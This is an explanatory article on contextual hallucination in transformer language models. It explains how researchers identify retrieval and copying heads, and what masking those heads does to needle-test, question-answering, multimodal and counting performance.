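# Retrieval Heads, Copying Heads and Contextual Hallucination in Language Models

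## What is a contextual hallucination, and where in a transformer could it arise?

A contextual hallucination is a statement by a language model that contradicts the text it was given, or that the text does not support, even though the text contains the information the model needed. These errors occur in summaries, in answers about uploaded documents, and in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system finds passages and gives them to the model along with the user's question. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) records an example in which a user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. One retrieved passage gives weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as a good time for 3D ultrasounds, and weeks 24 to 30 as the time for the best pictures. The model tells the user to book between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures".

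The model copied both numbers in that answer exactly from the passage but attached them to the wrong claim. Much of the research on these errors concerns retrieval heads and copying heads, a small share of the model's internal components that carry text from the document into the answer. When researchers disable these heads, models fail at lookup and invent answers. It is harder to tell whether the heads are also at fault when nobody has disabled them, and in the ultrasound case they may have copied the numbers correctly.

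### Unfaithful, untrue, unanswered

Faithfulness means agreement between an answer and its source, whether or not the source is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, showed how faithfulness and truth come apart. They worked with XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist. One article covers Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London and never gives the year of the election. A summarisation model added "2016". The year is right, and the summary is still unfaithful on that point. (The journalist's own summary added it too, so a model trained on XSum learns from examples that go beyond their sources.)

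Maynez and colleagues call this kind of addition extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, as when another system called Sadiq Khan, a rival candidate in the article, a "former London mayor". The ultrasound answer is also intrinsic. Human annotators found one kind or the other in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false as well as unsupported.

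Researchers disagree about how to treat additions that are true but absent from the source. Maynez and colleagues accept them where they improve a summary. Niu and colleagues count them as hallucinations and give them a separate label, which covers 13.5% of the hallucinated spans in their data. The stricter rule seems better for judging whether a model used its source, since a true addition still came from outside the document. It usually came from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can state without being given a source.

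A wrong answer to a question asked without a document is a different failure from a contextual hallucination, because the answer has no document to be unfaithful to. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu et al., 2024) adopts an existing distinction between closed-book and open-book errors and renames the open-book errors contextual hallucinations.

Knowledge conflict is harder to distinguish from contextual hallucination. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a case where the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training, and creates such cases by swapping names. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and in the altered passage the country declares war on Taiwan. The model answers Germany, which is true but unfaithful to the passage. Question-answering models trained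 on real Google queries gave the original answer in up to 20% of altered cases, and those trained on questions about news did so in up to 75%.

But a conflict is distinct from the error it may lead to. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ReDeEP* that conflicts can lead to hallucinations but don't always do so. Hallucinations can also occur without a conflict. In the ultrasound case, nothing suggests that the model had firm prior knowledge of the best weeks for pictures.

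Refusals and omissions should not count as contextual hallucinations. The question-answering prompt in RAGTruth instructs models to reply that they cannot answer if the passages lack the information. A model that gives this reply when the information is there has failed the user, but it has asserted nothing unsupported. The same is true of a summary that leaves out the main point. An experimenter who scores answers only as right or wrong will group these failures with invented claims, which is a problem when the experiment involves damaging the model.

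### How text gets from the document to the answer

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. At each token position it keeps a running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every component reads from it and adds its own output back. In each layer $l$, a set of attention heads adds to the vector at position $i$ first, and a feed-forward layer adds to it second:

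$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}_i, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^{l}\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\right)$$

Attention heads are the only components here that move information between positions, so anything the answer takes from the document has to pass through them. Llama-2-7B, a model that many of these studies use, has 1,024 heads. Each one computes

$$a_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

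where $X$ stacks the vectors of all positions up to $i$ and $d_k$ is a scaling constant. The first formula settles where the head looks. It scores every available token against the current one, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The second formula settles what the head writes: it passes each token's vector through the matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds up the results by weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable. A head can attend to exactly the right word and write something useless, and an attention map alone will not reveal it.

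Because a head's attention weights must add up to one, a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. It often puts it on the first token of the input, which researchers call an attention sink. According to *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), such tokens are presumably dummies with little meaningful signal. Anyone who simply adds up attention to the prompt can therefore mistake attention to a sink for use of the document.

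The best-known heads that copy are induction heads. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define them by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output raises that token's score. This requires two heads in different layers, because an earlier head must first mark each token with the identity of its predecessor. They had strong causal evidence that induction heads drive learning from context in small models without feed-forward layers. For large models, they rated their evidence as medium and mostly correlational. Wu and colleagues drew on induction heads when they searched for retrieval heads, which find the information needed to answer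 a question rather than the continuation of a repeated phrase.

### Where the remembered answer comes from

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that these layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and proposed a way to read them. Leaving out minor terms, the layer computes

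$$\text{FFN}(x) = f(x K^{\top})\, V$$

Each row of $K$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the preceding text. The function $f$ turns the match into a coefficient, and the layer adds the corresponding row of $V$, called a value, weighted by that coefficient. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, and human experts found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as phrases ending in a time range. The researchers also converted the values into word predictions. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed its key's strongest training example up to 3.5% of the time, against 0.0004% for random guessing, so matches were far more common than chance but still rare.

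*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) went further and hypothesised that facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, are stored in identifiable feed-forward neurons. The broad idea is still standard, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the evidence that feed-forward layers store facts as strong. The division of labour between feed-forward layers and attention is not that clean, though. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the search for knowledge neurons on 20 prompts and kept finding the same few neurons, whatever the fact was. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas deleting a stored fact would be expected to lower it. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023), zeroing the 1% of attention heads most important for a given fact cut the probability of the correct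 answer by about half in both GPT-2 and Llama.

Attention may also help move remembered facts to the output. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) describes a version of the theory in which a middle feed-forward layer recalls the fact and attention near the top copies it to the output. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) cites work that distinguishes "memory heads" from "context heads". So heavy feed-forward activity behind a wrong answer suggests, but does not prove, that the answer came from memory.

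To see what a layer contributed, researchers often use the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published in 2020. A transformer turns its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same step early, to the vector after layer $l$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^l) = \text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\, W_U$$

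LayerNorm rescales its input, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Comparing the readings before and after a feed-forward layer shows which words that layer made more or less likely. The readings are less reliable in the lower layers. Geva and colleagues found almost no match between values and next words there, possibly because those layers represent words in a different form from the output.

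An answer could therefore go wrong in several places. A head may attend to the wrong sentence, or attend to the right one and write too weak a signal. Later components may erase what it wrote; Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear out earlier information. Feed-forward layers may promote a memorized answer strongly enough to override the one in the context. The model may also copy each token correctly but get the relation between them wrong, as seems to have happened in the ultrasound answer. The output alone may not show which of these failures occurred.

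### What it takes to blame a component

The usual way to tell them apart is ablation, or masking, which means disabling a component and seeing what changes. The bluntest form sets a head's output to zero. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed every induction head in three models that had to predict artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads reduced accuracy little or not at all.

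A gentler variant zeroes only a head's attention to the document, which blocks that one route and leaves the others open. In another, Sun and colleagues replaced attention scores with random numbers, so that the head still produced output but drew it from arbitrary positions. They also tested amplification by multiplying the output of certain feed-forward layers by ten.

The induction experiment includes random heads as a control because removing any part of a network tends to do some harm. A head's depth also matters, so Sun and colleagues paired each of their 32 top copying heads with the nearest other head in the same layer. Neither control rules out that the chosen heads are important for everything. Testing that requires a second task that needs no document. A null result is also weak evidence, since another head may do the same job as the one removed.

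Even a well-controlled ablation supports only one of three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a component's behaviour predicts errors. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated passage as more suspect than a randomly chosen faithful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the detector ranks every hallucinated passage above every faithful one. A component's behaviour can predict errors without causing them, just as a thermometer can detect a fever without causing it.

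The second claim is that removing the component causes errors. Researchers commonly study this with the needle test, which hides one sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model to report it. Wu and colleagues hid a sentence that recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park above anything else a visitor to San Francisco could do, and checked that their models could not answer from memory.

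The third claim, that the component causes the errors an undamaged model makes, does not follow from the other two. Damaging a component can cause errors even if the undamaged model's errors usually have other causes. A study supporting the third claim should start from naturally occurring errors, show that the component misbehaved in those cases, and show that correcting it removes the error more often than the same adjustment to other components does. Sun and colleagues measured how their interventions changed the probability of truthful responses. This tests whether damage makes a faithful answer less likely, but it doesn't show what went wrong in the unfaithful ones.

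The choice of test data matters for the same reason. NQ-Swap, which *AdaCAD* (2024) describes as about 4,000 questions with the answer swapped in the source document, uses the method of Longpre and colleagues, so every example is a knowledge conflict. Niu and colleagues warn that hallucinations provoked in this way can differ substantially from natural ones. Their dataset, RAGTruth, contains 17,790 ordinary responses from six models, with unsupported passages marked by hand. At least one such passage appears in 43.1% of the responses. The models date from 2023, so this rate is weak evidence about current systems, but RAGTruth is still used as a test set, for instance in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

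Natural errors also vary in kind. In the RAGTruth task of describing a business from a data record, 209 of the 354 faulty stretches in GPT-4's responses came from how it handled empty fields, which models often read as "no". A better copying mechanism might not have prevented those errors.

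## How are retrieval heads and copying heads found?

To find retrieval heads, researchers run the model on a long text and record which heads attend to the word being copied as the model copies a sentence from the text. To find copying heads, they inspect a head's weights, without running the model on a text, to see whether attending to a word would tend to raise that word's own chance of coming next. A head can belong to one group and not the other.

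### Scoring a head by what it copies

Wu and colleagues ran the first kind of search on the needle test. At each step of its answer the model produces a token $w$, and every head spreads its attention weights $a$ over the input $x$. The needle $k$ occupies the positions $i_q$ in that input. A head counts as having copied $w$ if it meets two conditions:

1. The token belongs to the needle: $w \in k$.
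2. The position with the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds the same token: $j = \arg\max(a)$, with $j \in i_q$ and $x_j = w$.

If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, its score is the share of the needle that they make up:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "Maria hid the spare key under a broken green flowerpot", each of its ten words is one token, and the model repeats it without a mistake. One head's largest attention weight falls on each word as the model writes it, from "Maria" to "green", but falls on the first token of the input when the model writes "flowerpot". That head has copied nine of the ten tokens, so it scores 0.9. A head that copies only "green" and "flowerpot" scores 0.2. A head whose largest weight always falls one word too early, such as on "green" while the model writes "flowerpot",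 scores 0, even though that weight is almost always on a word in the needle.

The rule doesn't account for how large the attention weights are. A head that puts 31% of its attention on the right word gets full credit if no other token gets more, but no credit if the first token of the input gets 32%.

For each model, Wu and colleagues prepared three sets of question, needle and surrounding text. They tested each set at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths in each length, for 600 tests. A head's final score is its average over all 600, and any head above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

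Only about 3% to 6% of heads passed, in models from four families (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral). Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything, and the rest did so occasionally. A head could average 0.1 by copying one word of a ten-word needle in every test, or the whole needle in one test out of ten, so the researchers also counted how often each head copied at least one token. Twelve heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, and 36 in Yi-6B-200K, copied at least one token in every test. Weaker heads responded only to certain words or contexts.

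Retrieval heads seem to form during the original pretraining. Wu and colleagues found that the scores of all the heads in a base model had a correlation above 0.8 with those in versions trained further on long texts or for chat. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, found much the same with newer models and a different score. Of the 58 top text-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images as well as text, 46 were already among the top heads of the text-only Qwen3-8B.

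Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different training recipes. It would probably be low anyway, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Head 19 in layer 7 of a Llama model need not correspond to head 19 in layer 7 of a Qwen model, so two models could contain the same mechanism in different places and still show no correlation.

The figure of about 5% also depends on the cut-off score, the test texts and how the model is divided into heads. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 0.1. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) used a simplified version of the score and counted between 81 and 95 retrieval heads in the same OLMo model, depending on the test texts. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models that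 differ only in the number and width of their heads. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of the total.

### Reading copying off the weights

Elhage and colleagues looked for copying in a head's weights. Their test places the head's $W_{OV}$ between $W_E$, which turns a token into a vector, and the output matrix $W_U$. All heads share $W_E$ and $W_U$.

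$$M = W_E\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

The result has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is the change in $t$'s score when the head attends fully to $s$. The diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own score and should be mostly positive in a copying head.

Elhage and colleagues summarised the large matrix $M$ by its eigenvalues. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector if multiplying it by $M$ only rescales it, so that $vM = \lambda v$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Here $v$ stands for a weighted group of tokens, perhaps all the plural words. A positive $\lambda$ means, roughly, that attending to tokens in the group raises the scores of tokens in the same group. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head is unlikely to have mostly positive ones by chance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a small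 one-layer model without feed-forward layers were copying heads, and inspecting the weights by hand supported this result.

Elhage and colleagues caution that positive eigenvalues are not proof of copying. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to see why:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive. Attending to the first token raises that token's score by 4, but attending to the second lowers the second token's score by 1. A head with this matrix copies on average, but not for every token. In somewhat larger models, the researchers also saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than the words themselves. This helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

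For ReDeEP, Sun and colleagues replaced the eigenvalues with a cheaper estimate. It starts from the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries and also equals the sum of the eigenvalues (in the example, $4 - 1 = 1 + 2$). They supplement it with Gershgorin's circle theorem, which says that every eigenvalue lies in at least one of a set of discs. Each disc has a diagonal entry at its centre, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row:

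$$R_i = \sum_{j \ne i} |M_{ij}|$$

The researchers collect boundary points from the discs and count the outliers, which lie far outside the range of the middle half of the points. They then rank the heads by fewest outliers and by largest absolute trace, and add the two ranks to get the copying-head score.

This is a rough substitute because the ranking uses the absolute value of the trace, so a head that strongly lowers the score of whatever it attends to can rank as high as one that strongly copies. The difference matters because Sun and colleagues suspect that "copy suppression" heads of this kind erase information that copying heads have retrieved. The outlier count doesn't distinguish the two, because it depends on how the discs are spread out and not on whether the eigenvalues are positive.

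The shortcut may be unnecessary. Each head in Llama-2-7B passes information through a bottleneck of 128 numbers, so $W_{OV}$ is the product of a matrix $W_V$ that narrows the vector and a matrix $W_O$ that widens it again. The $128 \times 128$ matrix $W_O W_U W_E W_V$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $M$.

### How a head can pass one test and fail the other

The retrieval score depends only on where a head attends, and the copying score only on what it would write if it attended somewhere. A head that copies every token it attends to, but always attends to the previous token, would count as a copying head but score zero on the needle test because it never attends back to the needle. Such heads may partly explain why 10 of 12 heads copied in the small model of Elhage and colleagues, while only a few per cent of heads retrieved in the larger models of Wu and colleagues.

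Conversely, one head can attend to the right words while another copies them. The weight test can also miss copying in later layers. $M$ starts from the raw token vectors in $W_E$, which are close to what a head in the first layer reads. A head in layer 20 reads vectors that 19 layers have altered, and it may copy words from them in a way that does not show up in $M$.

A newer measure combines attention and writing. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, take the attention $a_j$ that a head gives to position $j$ and multiply it by how much the vector written from there favours the correct next token $y$:

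$$\phi_j = a_j\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot u_y$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector the head reads at position $j$, and $u_y$ is the part of $W_U$ that scores the token $y$. The method, called LOCOS, adds up $\phi_j$ over the needle and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the surrounding text. A head that favours the answer regardless of where it attends therefore gets no credit. In the paper's example, the model must answer "Yuki" and two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower". Ranking by attention would wrongly favour the first head, which gives those words 30% of its attention but adds nothing to the score for "Yuki", over the second, which gives them only 8% but raises the score by 1.3.

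Gema and colleagues also worked out three conditions under which their measure and the retrieval score must agree: the head writes the output direction of the token it attends to, different tokens have nearly unrelated output directions, and the head concentrates its attention on one position. These conditions are plausible when the model repeats a needle word for word. The first fails when the model needs to produce a different word from the one the head attends to.

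### Different heads for different words

All these scores average over many tokens. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead applied the two conditions of Wu and colleagues to each token separately, to determine whether a head was acting as a retrieval head at each step. They used random character strings as needles, in case the models had seen the standard needles in training.

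On average, about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B copied at each step, and 238 of its 1,024 heads (23%) copied at least once during the experiment. Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 best, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The index was 0.35, where 1 means identical lists. The overlap between the heads active at consecutive tokens was only 0.28. The share of heads that copied at least once varied considerably among the other four models, with 11% in Llama-2-13B and 36% in Qwen3-8B, for example.

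Lin and colleagues conclude that no fixed list, even a longer one, captures these heads well, but a long enough list does cover most of the copying. They note that the overlap falls to 0.12 when the fixed list grows to 100 heads. With an average of 13 active heads, however, the average overlap with a list of that length cannot exceed 0.13, even if every active head is on it. An overlap of 0.12 means that on average at least 12 of the 13 active heads were among the top 100, and by the same arithmetic at least 7 were among the top 20. The figures for the other models work out similarly. Well over a hundred of the 238 heads must therefore have taken part only rarely. The choice of heads at each step still matters, since masking the active heads did more damage than masking the same number from the top of the fixed list.

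The set of active heads changes from token to token, and the changes follow a pattern. A small neural network that received only Llama-3.1-8B's final internal state could identify about 84% of the heads active at that step, and about 83% of its picks were right. This is not very surprising, because the final state includes those heads' output. The same state also correlated strongly with the heads active two tokens later. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of planning, but the model was reciting a single string in the test, so the next few steps were fairly predictable anyway.

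### What exact copying misses

The retrieval score counts only words copied exactly. If a document has "physician" and the model writes "doctor", that word adds nothing to any head's score, even though the answer came from the document. Gema and colleagues computed the score on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions depend on the needle's meaning rather than its wording. The best head's score was 0.03, down from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test.

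Questions that require inference cause a subtler problem, because the answer may be a word from the text but the model has to infer which one. In one story from BABILong, another long-text test, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, grabs it again and goes to the kitchen, and the model is asked where the football is. A head that attends to "kitchen" as the model writes "kitchen" would satisfy the copying rule, but something else had to keep track of Daniel and the ball.

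Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement of copying altogether. They measure how much attention flows from the words of the question to the passages that contain the answer:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q}\; \sum_{d \in D^*} A^h_{t \to d}$$

Here, $q$ is the question, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $A^h_{t \to d}$ is the head's attention from question token $t$ to passage token $d$. A score of 0.4 means that, on average, 40% of the attention from the question tokens goes to those passages. Someone has to mark the relevant passages, but the method doesn't use an answer, so it doesn't matter whether the model would quote, paraphrase or infer it.

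The researchers call the top-scoring heads QRHeads. They found them using only 70 realistic examples, which were questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval test. The selection was fairly stable. When they instead used three separate samples of 128 search questions, any two of the resulting lists of 64 heads shared 50 to 57 heads.

QRHeads differ from the older retrieval heads in both the scoring rule and the data used to select them. Zhang and colleagues tested the two changes separately by using each group of heads to retrieve relevant passages in LongMemEval. In Qwen-2.5-7B, heads chosen by exact copying on the needle test retrieved 70.7% of the relevant passages. Switching to the new rule on the same test raised this to 79.7%, and also switching to realistic data raised it to 83.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were smaller, and the two changes contributed about equally.

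An image contains no words for a model to copy, so Li and colleagues adapted the QRscore for models that read text and images together. They also found that which heads rank highest depends on the length of the input. Of the top text-retrieval heads at 8,000 tokens, 71% were still among the top heads at 128,000 tokens, compared with 60% for images.

Different methods produce different lists of heads, even for the same model. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selected "CoRe heads" for sorting search results by relevance and compared them with the other two kinds. Gema and colleagues checked LOCOS against activation patching. This method takes one head's output from a run with the needle, inserts it into a run without the needle, and measures how far the right answer recovers. The table shows how many heads the lists have in common and how many two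 random lists would share on average.

| Model | Lists compared | Heads in common | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Needle-test heads and QRHeads, top 32 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Needle-test heads and QRHeads, top 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Needle-test heads and CoRe heads, top 8 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QRHeads and CoRe heads, top 8 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | Needle-test heads and CoRe heads, top 8 | 2 | 0.06 |
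| Qwen3-8B | LOCOS heads and patching heads, top 10 | 2 | 0.09 |

Most of these lists overlap far more than chance would produce, but no two share more than half their heads. This may be partly because the methods measure different jobs. The QRscore measures attention while the model processes the question, whereas the retrieval score measures attention as the model writes each word of the answer. One head could help locate the passage, and another could copy its words into the answer.

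It is therefore misleading to refer to a model's retrieval heads without naming the test, the text length and the cut-off used to identify them. If a study masks 30 heads from one list and finds little effect, the model may still rely on more important retrieval heads that another list might have included.

The original score is also limited for studying hallucination because its first condition requires the model to write a token from the needle. If the model invents a word that isn't in the needle, every head scores zero at that step, even one that was attending to the right sentence. Retrieval scores on an invented answer are therefore low partly by definition, and finding out whether the heads failed requires checking where they attended.

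## What happens when retrieval heads are switched off?

Masking a model's retrieval heads removes most of its ability to find a sentence in a long text, and the model often invents an answer instead. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with different needle tests from the ones they had used to find the heads. They masked increasing numbers of the top-scoring heads and, for comparison, equal numbers of random heads. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less.

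### From missing details to invented answers

The answers got worse in stages. When the researchers masked only the strongest heads, with retrieval scores above about 0.4, the models began to leave out details. Asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, a model would mention the sandwich but omit Dolores Park. With more heads masked, it suggested visiting the Golden Gate Bridge or going to the beach. These answers are contextual hallucinations, since the needle was still in the prompt. They are fluent and sensible, so the masking had not ruined the model's general command of language. The partial answers suggest that retrieval is spread across heads, and that weaker heads can recover part of a sentence when the strongest are masked.

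Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on more realistic tasks. They took recent news articles, which the model could not have seen in training, and had GPT-4 write a question and answer about one paragraph of each. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's words and the reference answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two settings they report. Masking random heads made no significant difference. The losses from masking retrieval heads were much smaller than those on the needle test, where performance collapsed.

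Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of answering exam questions (MMLU), school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions that require combining several facts (MuSiQue). When the model gave only its final answer, neither kind of masking had much effect. When it wrote out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought), masking retrieval heads seriously harmed its performance, and it overlooked important information in the question. The researchers suggest that the short answers came from the model's internal knowledge. This explanation is plausible for exam questions but less so for maths problems, where the numbers are in the question. A model of this size may solve so few maths problems without writing out its reasoning that its score had little room to fall.

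A later experiment separates the two explanations better. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which preceded LOCOS and has the same first author, masked heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct as groundwork for a decoding method. The model was tested on MuSiQue with and without the supporting passages. When it had the passages and answered directly, masking 10 retrieval heads cut its score from 58.8 to 51.5, while masking 10 random heads left it at 59.3. So short answers also get worse when they depend on a document. Without the passages, the score hardly changed, from 7.4 to 7.0, but it was already very low.

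Masking retrieval heads hurt chain-of-thought answers more than direct ones. With the passages available, chain-of-thought raised the intact model's score to 69.8. With 60 retrieval heads masked, it scored only 41.8, below the 46.0 for direct answers. With 100 masked, chain-of-thought scored 23.3 and direct answers scored 38.9. Masking random heads eventually made chain-of-thought score below direct answers too, but by a smaller margin (44.8 against 48.3 at 100 heads). Part of the harm to reasoning may therefore come from writing a long answer with a damaged model, since each step builds on text that includes earlier mistakes.

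### Masking the heads in use at each word

The experiments so far masked one fixed list of heads throughout the answer. Lin and colleagues, who found that the active heads change from token to token, masked a different set at every step:

1. Let the intact model choose the next token, then discard that token.
2. Find the heads whose largest attention weight was on the same token in the needle.
3. Mask those heads and let the model choose again.

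In Llama-3.1-8B, this ruined performance at nearly every combination of text length and needle position. Masking the same average number of heads, either from the top of the fixed list or at random, caused failures at only some combinations.

The result of this comparison is partly expected, because some of the heads at the top of a fixed list are idle at any given step. Masking 13 of them therefore removes fewer active heads than masking the 13 that are active. The experiment shows that the heads copying a word at a given moment matter for that word, but not that heads which copy only occasionally have a special ability that the regular ones lack.

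Lin and colleagues also tested whether other heads could take over. They masked up to $k$ of the active heads at each step and counted how many heads on the fixed list of 20 started copying only after the masking. Once $k$ reached 5, an average of 4.5 to 7 heads did so. These were not enough to preserve accuracy, which fell from 100% with no masking to zero at $k = 20$, a value larger than the average number of heads active at a step.

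The count of replacement heads is the highest reached at any step of an answer. The researchers chose this peak because retrieval often collapsed completely later in the answer, which would have lowered an average. As with the original retrieval score, a head that finds the right place gets no credit when the model writes a wrong token.

Only exact copies of the needle, a long random string, counted as correct, so an answer with one wrong character scored zero. A model that copied each of 20 tokens correctly 90% of the time would reproduce the whole string in only about 12% of attempts. A model could therefore have zero accuracy while still copying much of the string correctly.

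### Pictures and long documents

Li and colleagues masked 58 heads (5% of the total) in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, choosing those that sent the most attention from the question to the evidence. Masking them only while the model answered did much less damage than masking them while it read the prompt as well. The heads evidently contribute before the model starts writing, and a score based only on the writing stage misses that contribution.

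In one of their tests, the needle is a small picture hidden inside a larger one, and the model must pick the matching picture from several options. The researchers used two kinds of random control. For one, they drew 58 heads from anywhere in the model, and for the other, they drew as many heads from each layer as there were retrieval heads in that layer.

| Heads masked in Qwen3-VL-8B | Image retrieval accuracy |
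|---|---|
| None | 55.00% |
| 58 random heads | 35.70% |
| 58 random heads from the same layers | 22.84% |
| 58 image-retrieval heads | 0.00% |

Masking random heads from the same layers removed 32 of the 55 points, so most of the loss would have occurred with other heads at the same depth. A control that ignored depth would have exaggerated the effect specific to retrieval heads. The score of exactly zero is also odd, because a model that had no access to the needle but still chose among the options should sometimes be right by luck. The masked model had probably stopped giving usable choices in most cases.

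The effect of masking more heads supports this suspicion. On a test with long documents, masking the top 1% of image-retrieval heads left accuracy at 23.3%, and about 1% of outputs were repetitive. Masking 5% left accuracy at 10.0% with 6.4% of outputs repetitive, and masking 10% left accuracy at 3.3% with 28.4% repetitive. When asked about the second rung of a "ladder of causation", one model with masked heads kept repeating that it was "Rung 2". Li and colleagues chose 5% as their standard because a larger mask seemed to include heads that do more than retrieve.

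The heads also mattered outside the needle tests used to find them. When the researchers masked all the heads identified by any of four such tests, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 5.7% on questions about long documents and from 71.2% to 8.9% on questions about slides. Masking random heads lowered the scores less, but still substantially, to 32.2% and 52.6%.

On four sets of picture-based reasoning problems, masking lowered accuracy by an average of 24.3 percentage points when the model answered directly and 38.8 when it reasoned first. Li and colleagues read some of these answers and found several kinds of failure. Given a three-by-three table to be filled with the numbers 1 to 9, the model invented rows containing numbers up to 27. In other cases it replied that the problem did not give enough information, asked for clarification, or rejected all the options. Only the invented rows are clearly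 a contextual hallucination. All of these responses count equally as wrong answers in the accuracy scores, so the scores don't show how much of the drop came from invention.

### Counting records

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (September 2026), Shan, Hu and colleagues scattered short records of cities and their scores through essays of about 10,000 tokens and asked models to count the records. The study has some of the most careful controls. They selected the heads on one set of texts and tested them on others, and they took the control heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

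When the models answered immediately, the researchers masked heads that spread their attention over many records, only at the position where the model was about to give its total. In Qwen3-8B, masking 32 such heads changed the total by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for the control heads. In Gemma-4-E4B, masking 6 heads changed it by 24.7%, compared with 6.0%. This result is stronger than most of the others because errors could not build up over a long damaged answer.

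In their reasoning mode, the models list the records one by one before giving a total. The researchers looked for heads that attend to the next record. They let each model list all but the last record, then masked 128 heads in Qwen or 6 in Gemma for the rest of the answer. They tested ten cases per model, and here they excluded all the selected heads from the controls.

| Rise in failures, in percentage points | Selected heads | Control heads |
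|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, finding the next record | 60 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, final total | 100 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, finding the next record | 80 | 6.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, final total | 100 | 56.7 |

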